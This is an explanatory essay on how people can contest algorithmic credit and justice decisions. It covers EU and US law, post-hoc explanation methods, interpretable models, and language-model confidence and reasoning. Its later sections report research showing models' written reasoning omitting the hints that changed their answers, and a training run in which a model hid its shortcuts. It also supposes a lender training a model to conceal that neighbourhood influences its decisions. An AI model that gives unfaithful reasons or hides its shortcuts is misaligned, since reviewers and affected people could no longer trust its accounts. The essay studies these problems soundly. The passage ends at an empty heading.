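Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a lender may avoid it by having an employee genuinely review each refusal. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems that assess creditworthiness. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

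It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. The EU postponed much of the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July. Under the amended timetable in *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. A lender can argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before then, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any of them. An applicant can reply that the Annex III list already exists and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

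The reasons for the delay give some support to the applicant's reading. Legislators wanted to give companies more time because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and a lender doesn't need a technical standard to explain a refusal. Still, the lender's reading is plausible enough that applicants shouldn't count on Article 86 before December 2027. A transitional provision also largely exempts older systems until their design changes significantly, and this could cover scoring models already in use.

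Another EU law, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, may help sooner. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing, even in part, the consumer can ask for human intervention, an explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision.

### Improving, correcting and overturning

Maria might want to do three different things after a refusal: improve her record and apply again, correct a mistake in it, or show that the lender should have approved her anyway. The laws help with these to different degrees:

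| Law | Improving | Correcting | Overturning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Names the main factors, but not the change needed | Lets her dispute errors in her credit report | Gives no general right to a review |
| GDPR | Requires an explanation, which may show the change needed | Lets her see and correct her data | Lets her contest solely automated decisions |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Requires an explanation of the assessment | Lets her give her point of view | Lets her ask for a review |
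| AI Act, Article 86 | Requires the main elements of the decision | Adds no right to correct data | Adds no right to a review |

Colorado goes further than US federal law. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, its 2026 statute lets consumers correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review" after an automated system contributes to a refusal. The lender must also describe the system's role within 30 days, which it can do in its ECOA notice, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026). However, the state has adopted rules that specify when a company may decline a review, as PYMNTS reports in *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

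Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that explanations are much better for improving an application than for overturning a refusal. Applicants who ask what to change are accepting that the refusal was correct. To overturn it, they need evidence that it was wrong by the lender's own standards. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised Maria's chance of approval. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong about some application similar to Maria's, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about hers.

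They identify three kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal. The first is a wrong entry. If one of Maria's late payments belongs to someone else with the same name, and removing it adds 25 points, her score rises to 205 and she passes. The second is a fact the model didn't use, such as savings larger than the loan. The third is predictive multiplicity, where other models that are just as accurate would have approved her. They argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence.

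They are right that an explanation alone rarely proves a refusal wrong, but it can help an applicant decide what to check. If Maria learns that she would have got the loan with one fewer late payment, she knows it is worth checking both late payments on her record. As the scorecard showed, the American notice might not mention late payments.

Their argument also assumes that lenders will follow their own standards once they see the evidence. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but reading Maria's savings statements may cost more than it would earn from a small loan. If she has no right to a review, the bank can refuse to read them. Even if she has that right, she can't prove that she would have repaid the loan, because she never received it.

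### Are the reasons accurate in practice?

There is little public evidence on whether the reasons in real notices match the models behind them, partly because normally only the lender has both. In a supervisory report from January 2025, the CFPB said its examiners had directed lenders with complex scoring models to test and validate how they chose reasons. This suggests that some lenders had not done enough testing, but it doesn't show how many notices were wrong. CK's case is a rare documented example of a mismatch, since a good score can't explain why she failed a credit check. It was discovered because the result was absurd. An applicant with an ordinary record who receives a plausible but false reason would probably never notice.

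A regulator could look for such errors without understanding the model. It could take a sample of refused applications, change only the factors named in each notice to the average for people who narrowly passed, and run the model again. On Maria's scorecard, raising her points for card use and time at the address to those averages would give her a passing score of 225. If the notice had wrongly blamed the length of her credit history, changing that to the average would lower her score to 160. Passing this test wouldn't prove that a lender had named the most important factors, because raising Maria's points for card use and late payments would also get her the loan. But if most of the applicants still failed, the lender would have to explain why it had called those factors the principal reasons.

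## Do explanations of a model's decision withstand a hostile reviewer?

When a lender's model is too complex to interpret directly, the lender usually relies on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. Developers also use these methods to find faults in their own models, and in that setting everyone involved wants the explanation to be informative. But when a loan is refused, the two sides' interests conflict. The applicant's lawyer is a hostile reviewer who searches the explanation for grounds to overturn the refusal, while the lender would prefer the explanation to contain none.

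### How three methods work

Suppose a model refuses a loan only if the applicant's income is below $30,000 and their debt is above $10,000. Omar earns $29,000 and owes $40,000, so the model refuses him. Anyone who could read the rule would know why. The three most common methods of explaining a decision are for people who can't read the model and can only run it on different applications.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the model around a single case. It makes many altered copies of Omar's application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The features with the largest coefficients are the explanation. The explanation can change with how far the copies may differ from the original, which somebody has to choose. If incomes and debts vary by up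 to $5,000, some copies cross the income limit but none comes near the debt limit, so the explanation lists only income. If they vary by up to $40,000, it lists both. LIME also picks the copies at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as another source of uncertainty.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among the people who caused it. In an explanation they divide the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a baseline, which is some other applicant or group. Starting from the baseline, the method changes one feature at a time to the applicant's value, records how much each change moves the output, and averages the results over every possible order. For a model with d features, feature j receives

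φⱼ = sum over all sets J that exclude j of [|J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J with j added) − v(J)]

Here v(J) is the model's output when the features in J have the applicant's values and the other features have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in J come before j.

Counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, Omar's refusal divides up like this:

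| Baseline | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low income, low debt | 0 | 1 |
| High income, high debt | 1 | 0 |
| A group with 20% in the first row and 80% in the second | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the baseline applicant has neither low income nor high debt, then in either order, changing the first feature has no effect and changing the second causes the refusal. Averaging the two orders therefore attributes half the refusal to each feature. If the baseline applicant already has a low income, only debt differs, so the whole refusal is attributed to debt. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proves that when the baseline is a group, each feature's share is the average of its shares against the individual members.

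All four rows are correct by the method's rules, but they answer different questions, such as why Omar was refused when a well-off applicant wasn't, or why he was refused when other people on low incomes got loans. Supporters of Shapley values often cite a theorem that only one way of dividing the total satisfies certain reasonable conditions. But *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that analysts have applied the theorem to the model and the data in many different ways, each with its own answer. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), which examines the most widely used version of the method, finds that the values also change greatly when the analyst allows for correlations between features.

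A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Omar, who was refused a loan, would have got it if he had earned $1,000 more, or if he had owed $30,000 less. Both explanations are true, and somebody has to choose which to give him. Most methods look for the smallest change, but that requires a way to compare changes in income with changes in debt.

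### Who chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so a lender can choose among many valid explanations. This favours the lender, which has an incentive to choose one that is hard to challenge and can do so without lying or breaking the method's rules.

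Their experiments on public datasets show how many explanations there can be to choose from. They trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then used four methods to explain its prediction for the same person. One version of Shapley values gave age a large role, while another method ranked capital gains first. In a dataset of German loan applicants, a single counterfactual method could produce more than 100 different explanations for each person.

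Explanations also depend on the choice of model, even between models that perform about equally well. Two models that predicted diabetes progression agreed on 94% of cases, yet their Shapley values could differ clearly for a patient on whom they agreed. For a typical German loan applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random labels. The first was 96% accurate and the second 36%, but it was hard to tell from the Shapley values which was which.

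These experiments don't show that lenders take advantage of the choice. Two explanations can also differ without contradicting each other, because the methods measure different things. A regulator could remove much of the freedom by prescribing the method, its settings and the baseline, much as the CFPB's interpretation gives lenders two acceptable comparisons for a scorecard. But the lender would still choose the model, and the diabetes experiment shows that this choice alone can change the explanation. Other researchers have shown that a dishonest developer can make explanations misleading.

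Bordt and colleagues conclude that a reviewer who is allowed to run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for men and women. That is good advice for a regulator, but it doesn't help Omar, who has one refusal letter and no access to the model.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that disputing a LIME or Shapley explanation means disputing only an approximation of the model. This is true of LIME's linear formula but not of a counterfactual, because anyone with access to the model can run it once to check the claim that Omar would have got the loan with an income of $30,000.

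### What an honest explanation reveals

Even an honest lender's explanation may reveal very little about a complex model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues prove results of this kind in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026). They start with all the models the lender might be using that would refuse Omar, then keep only those that would also give him the same explanation. They call the explanation uninformative if the remaining models could still treat any finite sample of other applicants in every way that the original set could.

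By this test, Shapley values and ordinary counterfactuals are both uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, meaning a series of yes-or-no questions of any length. A deep enough tree can approve an applicant with exactly Omar's debt and an income of $30,000 while refusing one who earns $30,100. A counterfactual that tells Omar he would be approved at $30,000 therefore doesn't guarantee approval at higher incomes, though he would naturally assume it does. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a sufficiently complex model can fit any number of them and still decide other cases in any way.

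The same explanations become informative if the reviewer knows that the model is simple, for example that the tree uses at most five questions. A counterfactual is also informative if the lender can guarantee that it is the smallest change that would reverse the refusal, because any smaller change would then leave the refusal in place. Most software searches for a small change but can't guarantee that it is the smallest.

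This standard is demanding because it concerns what a reviewer can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what a reviewer could conclude with high probability. Few lenders would want a model that approves an income of $30,000 and refuses $30,100. But a reviewer who assumes the model doesn't do this is trusting the lender, so the reviewer could reasonably ask for evidence of how smoothly the model behaves as well as the explanation.

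### An error somewhere nearby

An applicant who contests a refusal, unlike one who only wants to do better next time, has to show that the model made an error. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the applicant shows | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged the outcome: she would have repaid | Facts the model didn't consider |
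| Epistemic contestability | Her true features meet the lender's own standard | A wrong entry, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar applicant | A counterfactual that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar applicant, perhaps without affecting any decision | A LIME coefficient that conflicts with a sound intuition |

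In their example of a conflict with intuition, which uses the German loan data, a model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Two nearly identical applications should get the same answer, and asking for 38 more should not improve an applicant's chances, so something is clearly wrong with the model. It was deliberately made poor, and its accuracy was 68% on data where approving everybody would be right 70% of the time.

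Yet the refusal may be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this with an invented model. Suppose a lender means to approve only people whose chance of repaying is above 50%, but its model doubles the true chance for people unlikely to repay. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A counterfactual shows that a very similar applicant with a true chance of 26% would get an estimate of 52% and be approved. The first applicant is right that the two should be treated alike, but the mistake is approving the second, whose true chance is also below 50%.

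### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues give three grounds on which a lender should reverse its decision, and incorrect data is the most convincing. If correcting the data changes the model's answer, the lender can hardly object that the new answer is wrong, because it relies on the model for every other applicant. The applicant still has to know what data the lender has on file, prove the right value and find out whether it changes the result. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to be able to run the model on a limited number of altered applications.

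The lecture slides *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (Garrett, 2025) quote a research handbook that describes errors in criminal justice data as "pervasive, systematic". Explanations are an inefficient way to find such errors. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned her debt-to-income ratio. Showing her the whole record would be easier and more reliable.

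Evidence that the model didn't consider, such as savings, is in principle a good ground for contesting a decision. Suppose 15% of applicants with Maria's record default, above the lender's limit of 10%. A third of applicants with her record have savings larger than the loan, and only 5% of that third default, compared with 20% of the rest. If Maria has such savings, the lender should approve her by its own standard. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the model makes the best possible use of it.

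In practice the lender has no model that includes savings and doesn't know the 5% figure, so an employee has to guess how much the new fact matters. Applicants also choose what to submit, and may mention savings but not a loan from a relative. The lender therefore needs to ask questions before it changes the decision. Neglected evidence is therefore a strong reason for a review, but it justifies a reversal only when it is decisive, as when a student accused of cheating produces dated drafts.

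### Should disagreement between models undo a decision?

The remaining ground for objection is predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models make different predictions about the same case. This can happen even when the models learn from identical data. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), randomness in training can be enough to make two models disagree about a typical case.

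Suppose a lender could have trained 100 equally good models that differ only in such arbitrary choices, and 70 would refuse Maria while 30 would approve her. The 70 are wrong if she should be approved and the 30 are wrong if she should be refused, so a lender that picked one model at random had at least a 30% chance of making the wrong decision. In general, the probability of an error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

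The smaller share can never exceed one half, so this result cannot show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. The bound is also weakest when the applicant's case seems strongest. If 90 models would approve Maria and the lender used one of the other ten, the guaranteed error rate is only 10%. To conclude that the refusal was probably a mistake, she must also assume that the majority is usually right. That assumption is often reasonable, but it fails if all 100 models learned from the same misleading data.

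Reversing a refusal whenever some equally good model would have approved the applicant is also unworkable, because the outcome would depend on how many models someone had trained. If each model independently has a 2% chance of approving a particular person, the chance that at least one approves is 18% with 10 models and 87% with 100. Combining the models and sending close cases to a person would be better. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that combining models and withholding a prediction when they disagree reduced conflicting predictions and improved accuracy.

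*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that many equally good models can exist without disagreeing much about individuals, so worst-case calculations may greatly exaggerate how arbitrary the predictions are. It suggests looking at where the models disagree, especially near the cut-off, and perhaps resolving doubtful cases in the person's favour. That rule suits sentencing, where the state should bear the consequences of an arbitrary choice. A lender has less reason to adopt it, because the doubtful applicants it approved would default more often than the lender's limit allows.

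If a person makes the final decision, the arbitrary choice of model might not affect the outcome. An agency could test this by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models' scores to show each official, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) did with people who review college applications.

### Enough for a review

Huang and Grote ask a person contesting a decision for enough evidence to trigger a review, which is less than the evidence needed to overturn the decision. An error about a similar applicant can meet that lower standard. The model refused the German applicant but would have approved a slightly larger loan, so the applicant has a good reason to ask an employee to review the refusal, even though it may be right.

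In discrimination cases, too, one counterfactual can be enough to justify reversing a decision. If a candidate would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he doesn't need to show that he was the best candidate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside, so their conclusion that explanations can't justify a reversal doesn't cover these cases. The difficulty is getting the right counterfactual, because an employer would rather tell the candidate that he needed another year of experience, which may also be true.

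Checking each protected characteristic separately is also not enough, because a model might respond only to a combination, as with Omar's income and debt. Changing only a candidate's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would get her the interview. Three characteristics give 7 combinations to test, and ten give 1,023, even if each has only one alternative value. These tests also miss indirect discrimination through a feature such as an address, because they leave the address unchanged.

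Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should choose their own questions and run the model several times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the statistics. Fixing the number of questions would protect other people's data and make the model harder to copy. Because the employer would no longer choose the explanation, the proposal answers much of Bordt and colleagues' objection. It also partly avoids the problem Günther and colleagues describe, because a candidate who finds one discriminatory answer doesn't need to know how the model treats anybody else. The main drawback, which Huang and Grote acknowledge, is the cost of the case workers.

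### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts and lenders should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones, whose calculations people can follow directly. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises one of her arguments, that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. But the paper defends post-hoc explanations in medicine, where doctors and developers mostly want the same thing.

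With the law professor Brandon Garrett, Rudin has argued for a "right to a glass box" in criminal justice. Garrett's slides give an example of a rule that predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does. It predicts that a person will be rearrested within two years if any of these is true:

- the person has more than three prior crimes
- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior crimes.

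Garrett contrasts this rule with the "up to 137 inputs" of COMPAS. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of those questions don't affect the risk score, but the rule is still far easier to contest. A defendant can check in a minute whether it applies to him and whether a mistake in his record affects the result. A 19-year-old man with no record can see that the rule predicts his rearrest based only on his age and sex, and he can ask the judge to disregard it. An opaque score might make the same prediction for the same reasons without his ever finding out.

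The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate. For data in rows and columns, such as credit records, recent studies find that the cost is small:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) | An interpretable version of a neural network against the original, on 55 datasets | 82.87% accuracy, against 83.05% for the original and 83.33% for several copies combined |
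| *XNNTab* (2025) | An interpretable neural network against XGBoost, a leading opaque method | Equal on two datasets, slightly worse on three |
| *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) | A review that includes a test of decision trees and lists on 16 pharmaceutical tasks | Opaque models were more accurate, but the penalty for interpretable ones was limited |

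If the largest gap in the first row held for a lender with 10,000 applicants, the interpretable model would make about 46 more mistakes. The choice of interpretable method also matters. *XNNTab* did better than standard interpretable models on nearly all of its datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression were best at predicting quantities. An explainable boosting machine mostly adds up one curve per feature, much like a scorecard with finer steps.

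However, models called "interpretable" vary widely in how open they are. The model in the first row bases each prediction on a weighted comparison with past cases. Maria could see which earlier applicants counted most, but a neural network calculates how similar they are to her, with no reasons she could dispute. The review in the last row also describes Andrew Bell and colleagues' study of public policy decisions, which found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability but also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. Courts should therefore ask whether the people affected can use a model to check a decision, even when its developer calls it interpretable.

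### Does tested performance matter more?

Some philosophers reply that a reviewer doesn't need to understand a model. As Huang and Grote describe the argument, a good record on suitable test cases is evidence that a model is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation. On this view, experts should do the testing, and everyone else should be able to rely on them, as patients rely on the experts who test medicines. Critics of a right to explanation add that nobody demands a full account of how a human loan officer reached a decision, so demanding one from a model is a double standard.

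The argument is strong for evidence such as face-recognition matches. Studies of how much accuracy interpretable models lose mostly use tables of data, and they don't show that an interpretable program could compare faces as well as an opaque one. A defendant also learns more from the false-match rate on similar photographs than from being told which parts of the face the program relied on.

It is weaker for credit and sentencing. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, for whom a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron in the body. Even if the model is right 95% of the time, he has a good argument that he is in the other 5%. He can make that argument only because he learned which feature influenced the prediction.

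Where an interpretable model is almost as accurate as an opaque one, a lender can have both a good test record and decisions that applicants can check. Maria couldn't learn from even an excellent test record that a late payment counted against her was somebody else's. It would be reasonable to require a lender that prefers an opaque model to show how much accuracy it would lose by switching.

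## Can a language model's stated confidence or written reasoning count as evidence?

A language model can explain its own answer without a separate method like LIME. A lawyer can ask one whether a signature is forged, how likely that is and why, and within a minute get an answer, a percentage and several paragraphs of reasons. The percentage and the reasons both come from the model whose answer is in question, even though they look like a calibrated probability and an expert's report. A reviewer needs outside evidence that answers given with that percentage are right about that often, and that the stated reasons led to the answer.

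### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask it for a percentage along with its answer, which researchers call verbalised confidence. This can be done even when the developer keeps everything else about the model secret.

Another way is to read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time (a word, part of a word or a digit), and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If it is about to complete a confidence figure that starts with "0.", it has a probability P(d) for each digit d. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines them like this:

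confidence = sum over the digits 0 to 9 of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

In a hypothetical example, a model that puts a 60% probability on the digit 9, 30% on 8 and 10% on 5 has a confidence of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.88. A variant called P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

The third way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. If eight of ten answers name the same person, the agreement is 80%.

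Token probabilities measure how likely text is to come next, and agreement across repeated answers measures how stable the answer is. Neither measures how likely the answer is to be true, and a percentage the model writes may not either. A reviewer can treat any of these numbers as the probability that an answer is true only after someone has checked them against known answers.

### How well the numbers match the facts

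On easy questions, a model's stated confidence works well for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. On the usual measure of how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three further answers scored 0.765 and 0.790. The scores don't measure calibration, and they are based on only 17 wrong answers.

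For six of those 17 errors, all three extra answers agreed with the original wrong answer. Repeating a question can reveal an unstable answer but not a mistake the model makes every time. Rewording the request for a confidence figure also changed the figure by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% cut-off. A party that can try several wordings in private can therefore pick the one that gives the most favorable figure.

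Confidence measures are less reliable on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 50 problems from a mathematics competition. The model got nearly all of them wrong. It gave a readable confidence figure for only three problems, with an average of 92%. On 50 difficult science questions, agreement, stated confidence and P(True) were only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

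Newer models have the same weakness to different degrees. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 leading models for their confidence and graded it with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 99% scores 0.29. Always stating 50% would score 0.25, so this model's confidence figures are worse than uninformative ones, even though most of its answers are right. In the benchmark, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline for calibrated random guessing.

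Training can improve a model's calibration, but the model may remain less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, using a measure that combines stated confidence with agreement. A new training method cut the gap from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those in the training data. On other kinds of question, it cut the gap from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is still nearly twice as large. According to *Position* (2026), calibration can also deteriorate after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training that developers use to make models better at difficult tasks.

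Judging whether a particular signature is forged is probably unlike answering a trivia question or solving a competition problem. A party that wants a court to accept a model's "90%" would need results from testing the same model, with the same wording, on signatures of known origin.

### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests this with difficult factual questions. What it calls the hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

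guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

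A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, because the denominator leaves out every question it got right. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures one can work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions, counting partial answers as declined:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that were right |
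|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but a reviewer with only a single answer to go on should trust it least. About a fifth of its answers were wrong, compared with about 1 in 25 of Argon's. A court would want the figure in the last column, though it applies only to questions as hard as these.

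The rate also depends on the model's settings. Carbon's 11% is for high reasoning effort, and Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% for medium effort. If an expert names the model but not the setting, the other side can't tell which rate applies.

Artificial Analysis (2025) blames guessing partly on tests that reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones, since a model that always guesses then scores higher. A developer's own figures may be no substitute for an outside test. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Both numbers are far below the 50% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model, so they probably measure something different, and a judge given a hallucination rate should ask what it is a percentage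 of.

### What a forecasting record is worth

Forecasting contests test AI probabilities on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a system cannot have memorised them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. The summer result therefore doesn't show whether the professionals were better or the teams were equal.

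Other evidence supports this. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had likely caught up with people who have outstanding forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to object because it sells human forecasts, but a record on questions that close within months is indeed weak support for a prediction about the next decade.

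A good forecasting record is evidence only about the system that earned it, so a party that asked an ordinary chatbot for a probability can't rely on another system's record. The summer result came from a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, trailing the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Even the winning system's record would be weak evidence that an isolated claim about the past is accurate. Suppose the system is given a company's case file and puts the probability that an employee deleted some records at 85%. Unlike the contest organisers, the company has a stake in the answer, and it chose both the question and the documents in the file. The organisers also announce the answers later, so a system that is often wrong loses points, but nobody may ever find out whether the employee deleted the records.

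A better test would use closed cases, much as Lund and Iyer suggest for forensic programs. Suppose the system returned 85% or more for 60 of 100 employees who had deleted records and for 6 of 100 who hadn't. The likelihood ratio for a figure in that range would be 10. If the starting odds were 1 to 10, the result would be even odds, or 50%, not 85%. The starting odds must also leave out everything in the file the system read. If a juror has already used the employee's emails to set those odds, multiplying by the system's ratio counts the emails twice. DNA software largely avoids this problem because it analyses only the DNA.

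### Are the written reasons the real ones?

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the answer. An argument can be sound without being faithful, and a reviewer may care only about soundness or only about faithfulness. If a model writes out a damages calculation, an accountant can check each line without knowing whether it influenced the total. If a model writes that a witness is unreliable because her dates are inconsistent, the reviewer also needs to know whether the model would have called her unreliable if she had a different name.

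To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint suggesting a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In an earlier version by Turpin and colleagues (2023), the worked examples in the prompt all had "A" as the right answer. The models chose "A" more often, their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their reasoning seldom mentioned the pattern.

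Another test, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), is to cut the model's written reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same whatever the text says, the text did not produce it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that some models keep writing long after their answer has stopped changing.

These results come mostly from older models, and they don't show that written reasoning never affects the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. A model that can't do a long calculation in one step has to use what it writes down. But it can produce an overall impression of a witness without writing out any steps, so a reviewer has less reason to trust its account of how it formed that impression. Disputed judgements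 in court are often overall impressions like this.

Training can also make reasoning less faithful. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

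Deliberate training could have the same effect. A lender might train a model never to mention an applicant's neighbourhood in its refusals, but the neighbourhood could still influence its decisions. The written reasons would then look better to a regulator but be less useful as evidence. A reviewer with access to the model can still test for this influence by running the same application many times with different addresses, whether or not the written reasoning is faithful.

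### Human experts rationalise too

Human experts also give reasons that didn't produce their conclusions. In 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The examiners didn't recognise the prints, and the researchers in effect planted a hint by telling them that the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification. The hint led three examiners to say the prints didn't match and left one undecided.

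It would therefore be a double standard to exclude a model's reasons only because they may be rationalisations. Human experts may rationalise too, but courts hear them because courts have ways of dealing with the problem. A lawyer can ask an examiner under oath whether the police mentioned a confession before the comparison. The examiner risks prosecution for lying and a damaged career for carelessness, and has to stand by the answer in later cases. If a lawyer asks a chatbot the same question, the reply is more text that may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion, and rewording the question may change the reply.

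A reviewer can repeat a model's analysis under different conditions, which gives models an advantage over people. A laboratory can run a model a thousand times with a confession in the file and a thousand times without it, then report how often the conclusion changes. A human examiner who has heard about the confession can't forget it and look again. The comparison would be better evidence of bias than most cross-examinations produce. It requires the exact version, settings and prompt, so a party that kept no record of them has given up the main advantage of using a model.

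### Chatbots in experts' reports

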